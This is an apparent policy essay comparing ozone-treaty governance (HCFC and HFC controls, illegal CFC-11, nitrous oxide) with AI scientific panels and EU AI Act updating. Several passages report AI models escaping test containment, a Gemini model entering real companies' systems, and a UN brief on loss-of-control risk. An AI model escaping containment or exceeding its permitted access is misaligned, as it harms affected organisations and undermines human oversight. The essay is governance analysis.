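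Some delegates thought the decision would do more for the climate than for the ozone layer. Estimates of the emissions it would prevent ranged from 18 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The parties were already using a rule about ozone for a second purpose, which resembles what Kathleen Thelen called conversion. They could do this quickly because HCFCs contain chlorine and were already on the list.

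### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next generation of substitutes, contain no chlorine or bromine and do almost no damage to ozone. But they can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Environmental groups warned at the 2007 meeting that replacing HCFCs with HFCs might create a larger problem than it solved.

No adjustment, however strict, could have controlled HFCs. For each group of ozone-depleting chemicals, the treaty limits a country's total, calculated by multiplying the tonnes of each chemical by its *ozone-depleting potential*, the damage it does to ozone compared with the same weight of CFC-11, and adding the results. HFCs score zero, so a country could produce any amount without raising its total. To control them, the parties needed a second unit, carbon dioxide equivalent, and a second reason for limiting chemicals,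 their effect on the climate.

The parties also needed a legal argument for controlling HFCs. The Vienna Convention defines "adverse effects" to include changes in climate, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) cites the duty to protect people against such effects as the justification. The argument is a little strained, because the convention is about activities that modify the ozone layer, and HFCs barely do. But countries had adopted HFCs largely because the protocol was phasing out the chemicals they replaced, so its parties could reasonably regard HFCs as their responsibility.

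The European Community, India and Indonesia had argued in 2007 that the UN climate convention was the proper place to deal with the warming effects of the phase-out. The case for using the Montreal Protocol instead was mostly practical. The climate regime limits emissions, which come from millions of leaking machines, while the Protocol limits production and consumption, which involve far fewer companies. The Protocol also had a fund and decades of experience with the same industry.

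Island states led by Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an HFC amendment in 2009. The parties adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation and an all-night session, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. It limits HFCs to a falling percentage of each country's baseline:

| Group | First limit | Later limits | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 90% from 2019 | 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
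| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 95% from 2020 | 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 100% from 2024 | 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 100% from 2028 | 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042 | 15% from 2047 |

The baselines are generous. A country in the third group takes its average HFC consumption from 2020 to 2022 and adds 65% of its HCFC baseline, to leave room for switching from HCFCs to HFCs. If it averaged 100 units of HFCs and its HCFC baseline was 60, its limit is 100 + 0.65 × 60 = 139, so its HFC consumption can rise 39% above that average under the freeze.

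World production and consumption of HFCs nevertheless peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties met their first targets. The Ozone Secretariat projects that the amendment will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it, up from the 169 recorded in November 2025 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). The amendment takes effect later for parties that ratify later. Pakistan, for example, ratified in October 2025, and the amendment took effect there in January 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

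### Stricter limits and new dangers

The two changes followed very different timetables:

| | HCFCs (adjustment) | HFCs (amendment) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal | March 2007 | 2009 |
| Adoption | September 2007 | October 2016 |
| Entry into force | May 2008 | January 2019 |
| Time from proposal to entry into force | 14 months | About 10 years |

Changing how strict the treaty was proved much easier than changing what kind of danger it dealt with, but measuring from the formal proposals exaggerates the difference. The HCFC adjustment took about six years from the first suggestion in 2001 to adoption, almost as long as the Kigali negotiations. In both cases the opponents had to change their minds first, and the adjustment procedure mainly saved time after that.

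The need for ratification doesn't explain the seven years of talks either. The London Amendment needed ratification too, and the parties adopted it within three years of signing the original treaty. It added chemicals that harmed ozone by a mechanism everyone already accepted. With HFCs, the parties first had to settle whether the treaty should cover climate change, and whether developing countries should pay to abandon chemicals that the treaty had recently encouraged them to adopt.

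### The illegal CFC-11 of 2018

By 2010 all parties should have stopped making CFCs, apart from a few exempted uses. The treaty checks this mainly through each country's own reports of production, imports and exports, so a country that doesn't know about an illegal factory won't report it. This reliance on self-reporting has the same weakness as the IAEA's inspections before 1991, but the ozone regime can also draw on scientists' measurements of the air.

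The method estimates emissions from how quickly the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere falls. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.2 million tonnes and sunlight destroys about one part in 52 each year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 46,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 54,000 tonnes. Some of this is normal, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades. If the yearly fall then slows to 33,000 tonnes, emissions have risen to 67,000.

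Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported an increase of about that size in *Nature* in May 2018. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The pattern of gases reaching Hawaii suggested a source in eastern Asia. Within weeks, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers had told its investigators they were using CFC-11. In 2019 another team traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mostly Shandong and Hebei provinces, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of the wind.

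China inspected foam companies, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. According to papers published in 2021, annual global emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. The rise had gone unnoticed for about six years, but it was largely reversed little more than a year after it was discovered.

This was a success for monitoring that did not depend on the regulated countries, but it was partly luck. The factories happened to be upwind of two good stations, and scientists could not locate the rest of the increase because much of the world has no such coverage. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on arrangements for the countries that would host them. They also considered HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that some chemical plants produce as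 a by-product. Air measurements still show more of it than countries report. The parties asked for further analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

The CFC-11 episode also tested only part of the regime. Everyone already agreed that CFC-11 was dangerous and illegal, so the new evidence required enforcement but no change of theory.

### What the treaty still leaves out

Nitrous oxide is a harder test. It contains neither chlorine nor bromine, but in the stratosphere some of it turns into nitric oxide, which destroys ozone through a similar cycle. A tonne does about 1.7% as much damage as a tonne of CFC-11, but people release roughly 10 million tonnes a year. That does as much damage as about 170,000 tonnes of CFC-11, or two and a half times the world's CFC-11 emissions at the height of the illegal production.

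In 2009 A. R. Ravishankara and colleagues calculated that nitrous oxide had become the most important ozone-depleting emission. Ravishankara was then a co-chair of the treaty's own scientific panel, so the finding reached the parties directly. They could have proposed an amendment to control it without changing the treaty's purpose, but they have not adopted one. Most human emissions of the gas come from fertiliser and manure, so controls would affect hundreds of millions of farmers, who have no simple substitute for nitrogen.

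The treatment of HFCs and nitrous oxide suggests that the founding theory was not the main obstacle. The parties eventually controlled HFCs, which do not harm ozone, because they could use methods they already knew, but they left out nitrous oxide, which does harm it. The UN climate convention covers nitrous oxide, which gives the parties some excuse, but it also covers HFCs.

Another gap comes from the treaty's definition of production, which excludes chemicals used entirely as *feedstock*, or raw material for other products. The exclusion is based on the assumption that almost none escapes. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the scientific panel's 2022 assessment found that HFCs, HCFCs and some CFCs still used as feedstock were leaking more than expected. The panel's next assessment was due at the end of 2026. Countries have to report feedstock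 use, so the parties at least know how large the exempt category is.

The treaty exempts methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine, and it does not control several short-lived chlorine and bromine compounds. The European Union proposed action on some of these compounds in 2007 but withdrew the proposal after the United States replied that they posed no significant threat.

None of these gaps has stopped the ozone layer's recovery. The advocacy group IGSD, in *Montreal Protocol’s Kigali Amendment 10th Anniversary* (2026), says the ozone layer should recover by 2066. That date is the 2022 assessment's estimate for Antarctica, and ozone over most of the world should recover about 25 years earlier.

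### Why AI is a harder case

Proposals for AI treaties often cite the Montreal Protocol. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and payments that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It also helped that few companies made CFCs. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply in the 1980s.

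AI has some of this concentration, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that AI involves more diverse actors, moves faster and has more immediate effects on competition. Unlike a CFC factory, an open-weight model can be downloaded and modified by anyone.

A bigger difference is that manufacturers could replace CFCs with substitutes, so the treaty never required anyone to give up refrigeration. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international body for the most advanced AI research and a global moratorium on unauthorised models, cites the switch from CFCs to "safer HFC technology" as a precedent. A moratorium would stop most developers from building the product, which is closer to banning refrigeration than to changing the gas. The example is also awkward because the Kigali Amendment now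 restricts HFCs.

A fund is the condition governments could most easily copy, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests economic arrangements for countries or companies that safety rules would put at a disadvantage. In November 2026 the ozone parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money. The fund pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of complying, such as the difference in price between two production lines. The cost of delaying an AI model would be much harder to calculate, since a government might fear losing a military or commercial lead that nobody can price.

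The ozone treaty also has a common unit of harm, which lets scientists convert any mixture of CFCs into one number. They can measure the total in the air without relying on producers' reports. Nobody has such a unit for AI. Training compute is the nearest equivalent, but it predicts capability less and less reliably, and governments rely on companies to report it.

The parties to an AI treaty with an adjustment clause could therefore raise or lower a compute threshold within months. The clause would be of little use if the harm came from models below any plausible threshold, or from software that recommends which people to bomb, because the parties would first have to agree to extend the treaty to cover these systems.

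## Independent scientific bodies as a check on a founding theory

Before governments extend a law or treaty to a new danger, somebody has to show them that the danger exists. The parties to the Montreal Protocol rely on their assessment panels for this, and since 2023 governments have set up several scientific bodies for AI. The scientists on such a body can warn governments that a regime is focused on the wrong danger only if they are free to study dangers outside the regime's founding theory, can get evidence about them, and can publish their findings unaltered. The warning may still achieve little if nobody is required to respond. None of the main AI bodies meets all of these conditions.

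### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 asked for a shared summary of the science of advanced AI, and the British government commissioned it. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the work. Bengio and colleagues published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second.

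Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one representative. The think tank IISD says that these representatives shape the report's scope and review its drafts, and that the secretariat works inside Britain's AI Security Institute. The writers have full discretion over the content, so a government can object to a passage but cannot remove it. IISD's list of countries represented includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

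Bengio and colleagues summarise existing research in the International AI Safety Report. They cannot require companies to hand over test results or incident records, they make no policy recommendations, and no government has to reply to them. They also narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition, so independence did not broaden their view over time.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, no more than two of whom can share a nationality or an employer. The secretary-general runs an open call and recommends a list of members for the General Assembly to appoint. According to the Inquirer, Secretary-General António Guterres chose from more than 2,600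 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them. An American diplomat called the selection "nontransparent" and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Two Americans still joined the panel, as did two Chinese members.

States created the largest gap in the panel's coverage, military AI, before anyone joined the panel. In June 2025 a draft of the resolution, published as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only to describe an earlier agreement. The next draft made non-military AI the subject of the resolution. By 17 July the text limited the panel's own activities to the non-military domain, and the final resolution kept that limit.

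The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July 2026, after about three months' work. Its members had full discretion over the text, which reflects a broad consensus, though no member is committed to every point. They covered a wide range of harms, including job losses, cyberattacks, environmental damage, chatbots that reinforce delusions, and medical mistranslation in neglected languages. They also listed questions they could not answer with confidence, such as how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons and whether existing rules on AI work. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, few of which measure their real-world effects.

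The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can issue shorter briefs on any non-military subject it thinks necessary. It released the first on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: its goal differs from what they intended, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. The panel found that all three had come together in a real system. It also concluded that the governance challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents, which can act on their own through whatever tools people connect to them. In July its members had already written that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and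 users.

This is close to telling regulators that they are watching the wrong thing, because California's law and the EU's chapter on general-purpose models both start from the model. But the resolution does not require any government to respond. The co-chairs present the panel's annual report at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and can hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. At the launch in July, Guterres told governments that "what we do with it is now up to all of us" (UN News, 2026). The panel's reports also cannot recommend policies, so Bengio, one of the co-chairs, went further than they can when he called for licensing of the most advanced AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did so at the Security Council in September.

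The panel also depends on its sponsors. The resolution provides support only "within existing resources" and encourages donations, which have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. During the session that opens in September 2027, before the first members' terms end, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel. Members who expect a difficult vote might soften their findings, although nothing so far suggests that they have.

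### The European Union's panel and its alerts

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel with a formal role in enforcement. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence.

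The panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning about a general-purpose model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes two grounds for an alert. Either the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU, or it suspects that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The procedure then has four steps:

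1. Any member can decide to prepare an alert without waiting for a request.
2. More than half of all the members, or 31 of the 60, must vote to issue it.
3. The AI Office must process it within two weeks, but if officials ask for more information, the two weeks don't start until they have it.
4. The office then decides whether to use its powers, which include demanding documents and evaluating the model, or closes the alert.

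The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company data, but not when it closes an alert. The panel also gets company data through the office. An expert whom officials have appointed to lead a task can request a company's documents if a third of the members, or 20, support the request. Officials decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and only the experts assigned to that task may see the documents. These limits protect trade secrets, which matters if companies are to provide honest information. But the AI Office also helps run the panel's secretariat, so the experts rely heavily on the regulator they are supposed to warn.

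An alert can correct a proxy for risk, such as the Act's compute threshold, more easily than it can correct a founding theory. If a developer trained a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and it turned out to be excellent at hacking, the panel could issue an alert and the Commission could then designate the model as a systemic risk. If the harm came instead from a simple hiring program or the home-care company's booking agent, the panel could issue an alert only if it traced the problem to a general-purpose model and showed a risk across the EU.

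The panel's first real test came when AI models escaped containment during testing. It held a special meeting on 9 October, and its members contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials asked the companies about every breach, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention an alert.

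It is unclear how far the Act covers these incidents. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), legal experts question the reach of the EU's powers after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment. If the rules apply only once a company has put a model on the European market, the panel could correctly identify a danger in an unreleased model that the AI Office might have no power to deal with. The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

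### What each body covers

| Hazard | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN panel, first report | EU panel, first areas of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Non-military part only | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job losses | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Bias | Left out, but in the 2025 edition | Yes | Perhaps, under "socio-technical risks" |
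| Environmental harm | Left out, but in the 2025 edition | Yes | Not listed |
| Military targeting | No section on it | Excluded by its mandate | Outside the AI Act |

All three bodies study the dangers that already worry security officials, but none examines software that recommends which people to bomb. Diplomats in Geneva therefore have no independent assessment of whether that software does more harm than the autonomous weapons they are discussing.

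### The climate panel's longer record

Governments have a larger role in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. They approve the outline of each report and nominate many of the authors. Scientists write the chapters, which governments accept without editing. But governments must agree by consensus on every line of the Summary for Policymakers, which is the part most officials read. Authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, and any government can hold up wording it dislikes.

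At a session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in Berlin in 2014, some governments objected to figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income, which could have affected arguments about who should cut emissions most. The figures were removed from the summary but stayed in the full report. The summary lost useful information, but governments that have approved a text line by line will find it harder to dismiss the findings later. Governments don't approve the UN panel's work on AI in this way, so one that dislikes the work can say that it never accepted it.

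The evidence on whether the IPCC has been too cautious is mixed. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues (2012) compared its projections with measurements and found that sea level rose by about 3.2 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2011, 60% faster than the central projection of 2.0, but that warming closely matched the projections. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, excluding any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC did not think it understood the process well enough. Some errors overstated the danger, such as the same report's false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

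Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attributed this more to professional norms of restraint and fear of being accused of exaggeration than to government interference. If they are right, preventing governments from editing an AI body's text will not be enough to avoid the problem. Leaving out a poorly understood danger can also lead readers to treat it as zero, much as British officials planned for a new coronavirus as though the unknown part of the risk were small. The UN panel's list of unanswered questions helps, provided officials don't read a gap in the evidence as reassurance.

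### What makes an assessment influential

The standard study of how scientific assessments gain influence is *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues. They drew on cases such as climate change and acid rain, and concluded that an assessment changes decisions when its audience finds it *salient* (relevant to a choice they face), *credible* (scientifically sound) and *legitimate* (fair to their interests). Improving one quality can damage another. For example, inviting governments to edit a text may make it more legitimate to them but less credible to scientists.

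The qualities also depend on the audience. In the same book, Frank Biermann described how Indian officials and experts distrusted early climate assessments that included few scientists from developing countries. The UN panel's geographical balance should help with this, but it did not win over the American government, which objected to both the panel's UN setting and the selection of its members.

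The IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming is a good example of salience. Governments requested it when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and the report, published in 2018, found that limiting warming to that level would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero around 2050. Several governments soon adopted such targets. But at the UN climate talks that December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. It influenced governments that were willing to use it but could not make the others respond.

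This research may mislead anyone designing an AI body, because an assessment can look influential when governments were already prepared to accept its findings. Governments will seldom be as ready to accept a finding that their regime's founding theory is wrong. The parties to the ozone treaty, for example, have a highly respected scientific panel and still have not controlled nitrous oxide.

### Whether experts inherit the theory of their commissioners

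Critics can object that an assessment body is unlikely to challenge a founding theory if people who hold that theory choose the body's subject, experts and staff. The EU panel fits this description best. The European Commission lists dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and the measurement of compute among the panel members' areas of expertise, and these are the concerns of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The International AI Safety Report is a less certain case. Its secretariat sits in the British institute that gave up bias as a focus in February 2025, and the report's next edition left bias out. Bengio and colleagues said they omitted it because other bodies were covering the subject, and there is no evidence that the institute influenced the choice.

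The table shows how much control each body's commissioners keep:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The chair and writers, with government nominees | The panel, within the non-military limit | Mostly the AI Office, but members can start alerts | Governments approve each outline |
| Who picks the members | Governments nominate the advisers | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The Commission | Scientists elected to its bureau, mostly from government nominees |
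| Power to demand company data | None | None | Only through the AI Office | None |
| Do governments edit the text? | They comment, but the writers decide | No | No | Yes, the summary |
| Who must answer | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office, if the panel issues an alert | Nobody |

One reply from supporters of these bodies is that experts can choose their own topics. The UN panel has the most freedom to do so, and its brief on the Hugging Face break-in shows that it can move quickly. Members of the EU panel can suggest topics but must discuss them with the AI Office. The EU also has a separate ethics group that can start work on its own initiative, and in November 2026 it published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. However, the UN panel still cannot take up military AI, and an EU alert cannot cover a simple hiring program.

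Another safeguard would be a right to publish dissenting chapters, so that a minority could put a neglected danger on the record. None of the three AI bodies has a formal procedure for this, though the UN panel's mandate to document scientific disagreement partly substitutes for one. On the EU panel, 25 members who saw a danger that the others doubted would have enough votes to back a request for data but not to issue an alert. However, companies could use a weak dissenting chapter to make a settled question look open.

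Rotating membership brings in people who did not help to write the earlier assessments. The UN and EU panels both have fixed terms, although EU members can be reappointed. The International AI Safety Report also has some turnover, although Bengio has chaired both editions. Bronwyn Fox represented Australia on the report's advisory panel for the 2025 edition (Australian Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2025*, 2025), and Liming Zhu did so for the 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues). But if the same officials choose the replacements by the same criteria, the new members may share their predecessors' assumptions.

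The last reply is that several panels with different commissioners will catch what any one of them misses. Suppose three panels each have a 30% chance of noticing a neglected danger. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they read the same studies and consult the same people, so that they all notice it or all miss it, the chance stays at 30%.

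The existing panels are only partly independent of one another. They have different commissioners and mostly different members, but Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. The UN panel's first report also cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly and adopts its idea of an "evidence dilemma". Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. A panel that worked from court records, complaints and hospital data would probably add more than another panel of experts in testing advanced models, because it would start with people who had been hurt and then look for the cause.

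## Horizon scanning, delegated updating and falsification triggers

Governments can prepare in three ways to change their rules when an expert panel finds a neglected danger. *Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for early signs of new hazards. *Delegated updating* means that legislators let an executive body change technical parts of a law. A *falsification trigger* requires a regime to reconsider its founding theory. Governments already use horizon scanning for AI, and the European Union's AI Act includes delegated updating, but none of the main AI laws contains a falsification trigger.

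| | Horizon scanning | Delegated updating | Falsification trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Early signs, expert opinion, scenarios | Evidence about one item in a law, such as a threshold | A measurement that legislators chose in advance |
| Decision | Ministers choose whether to respond | An executive body chooses whether to change the item | Nobody chooses, because reaching a set level forces a review |
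| Output | A report | A new number or a longer list | A review of the theory |
| Usual failure | Nobody acts on the report | Officials revise the item and leave the theory alone | Poor data keep the measurement below the level |

### Searching for early signs

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, ranging from the work of single government units to international projects. It finds that early signals are hard to interpret. This is understandable, because most surprising results in a new field come to nothing.

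In Britain, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology department on a set of AI scenarios. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes them as tools for testing policies and warns that they are not predictions. In the mildest of the five, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In the most extreme, AI takes off, with strong economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". Officials could check whether a rule that covers only the largest training runs would still cover the dangerous systems in all five.

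The office wants every department to use the scenarios as a shared baseline. That should make policies more consistent, but it will also tend to make departments overlook the same things. British pandemic planners, for example, used influenza as their shared baseline.

Horizon scanning can produce evidence against a regime's founding theory. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that in April 2026 security researchers at the Alan Turing Institute argued that scale alone was unlikely to produce the next breakthroughs in frontier AI. They expected these to come from a mix of techniques, hybrid systems and specialised models. This challenges the theory behind compute thresholds, but the researchers were advising Britain, which has no such threshold in law. The EU does, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November its AI Office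 gave the Act's Advisory Forum a stocktaking of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The forum can advise the Commission but can't change the Act.

There is little evidence that horizon scanning changes rules. One of the better examples is a 2004 British government study of future flooding, which people often credit with helping to raise spending on flood defences. The floods of summer 2007 must also have helped, and spending more on a known danger is easier than regulating a new one.

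The EU's new ban on "nudification" apps, by contrast, responded to a harm that was already visible. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the simplification law that contains the ban, legislators justified it by the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems.

### What the European Commission can change

For some parts of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt a *delegated act*, which changes the law without a new vote by legislators. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, objects within three months, and either can extend that period to six. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt these acts. When the European Union restated these rules in 2026, it kept the power's five-year term, which began in August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Adjustments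 to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, require the parties to agree or to vote.

| Part of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Main limit | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Change the number and add benchmarks | Parliament or Council can object | The threshold is still 10^25 |
| Individual models below the threshold | Designate a model as a systemic risk | It must match the capabilities or impact of models that qualify | Unclear whether it has designated any |
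| High-risk uses | Add, change or remove a use | Only within eight existing areas | The first review proposed no change |
| Prohibited practices | Report a gap and propose a law | Parliament and Council must legislate | They added a ban in July 2026 |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but sets no deadline. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary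 legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

Work on the criteria for systemic risk moved further down the same list of priorities, although those criteria are more closely related to what makes a model dangerous than the number is.

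Designation is probably the most useful of these powers, because officials can deal with one worrying model without waiting for a new threshold. For example, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The argument rests partly on the kind of data that ESM3 takes in and produces. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which the Act defines as one that is competent at a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel, but it has to designate models one at a time.

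To add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission has to show that it is at least as risky as those already listed. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that nobody has published a specific method for calculating that risk. The use must also belong to one of the eight areas that legislators chose, such as employment or essential services. The home-care company's booking agent might fall under essential services, but a companion chatbot that makes its users lonelier would be much harder to place.

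### The first yearly review

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Commission doesn't have to consider adding new areas of high-risk use until August 2028, four years after the Act came into force, and its first review of the whole Act is due a year later.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) was the first yearly review. Most of the national governments that officials consulted saw no need for change. A public consultation received 547 responses, and about a fifth of respondents wanted to add something to the high-risk list.

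Officials also reviewed 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. They excluded almost half, including copyright disputes, privacy violations and military uses, because these fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. They also excluded another 10% or so that involved products with separate rules, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles, as well as hazards that had not yet harmed anyone. They examined about 30%, or roughly 1,140 incidents, in detail.

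This was a sensible way to answer the question set by the law, which covered only the two lists. But it sorts evidence by the Act's categories, so a danger that fits none of them is excluded at the first step. The Commission acknowledged this problem with self-help chatbots that offer mental health support. It could not place most of them under any listed high-risk use, and decided to monitor them.

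The review did find one gap, the sexual images that "nudification" apps make. The Act already banned AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour, but the person in an altered photograph has not been manipulated. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the ban on these apps was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the Parliament included a similar one. The Commission's review appeared in May, so it can only have confirmed what legislators had already decided.

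The Commission argued for leaving the lists unchanged largely on the grounds that nobody yet had experience of applying them. That was true, but legislators then postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, so a review that waits for practical experience of those rules can't happen until at least 2028. Harms that the rules don't cover will continue in the meantime.

### California's review of its definitions

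In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the governor's expert group (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sensibly recommended that policymakers be ready to revise or replace a threshold's metric as well as its value. The group also thought officials could use reports of harm to find gaps in existing law.

SB 53 requires a yearly review, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. In principle, the Department of Technology could advise replacing training compute as the proxy in the definition of a frontier model, but only legislators could make the change. The review doesn't have to consider how the law defines harm, and Governor Newsom's proposals for wider incident reporting came from outside it.

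Both systems therefore let officials update how the law finds the danger without requiring them to ask whether it has the right danger. Proposals for better updating often have the same limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts should revise compute limits regularly, and move a limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. This method would keep up with better algorithms but would not detect a harm unrelated to training compute. Even the most detailed framework for updating the EU's threshold leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs, as Ansari points out.

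### Writing down what the regime assumes

Military planners have a method that comes closer to testing a theory. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army around 1990. Planners first list the assumptions behind their plan. Then they pick out those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning the plan would need major changes if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of these they choose *signposts*, or signs that the assumption is failing. They also plan actions to keep the assumption true and to prepare for its failure.

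A compute threshold depends on the assumption that serious danger comes mostly from models above it. To help keep that true, a government might require large developers to stop others from copying their models through distillation. It might also start collecting incident reports about small models now, in case the assumption fails.

*Adaptive policy pathways* come from water management. In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described how planners can work out in advance when each measure will stop meeting its goal (its "tipping point") and which measures could replace it. Britain's plan for the Thames Estuary uses a similar approach. Officials track indicators such as sea level. In 2023, after their first major review, they brought forward the date for raising river defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

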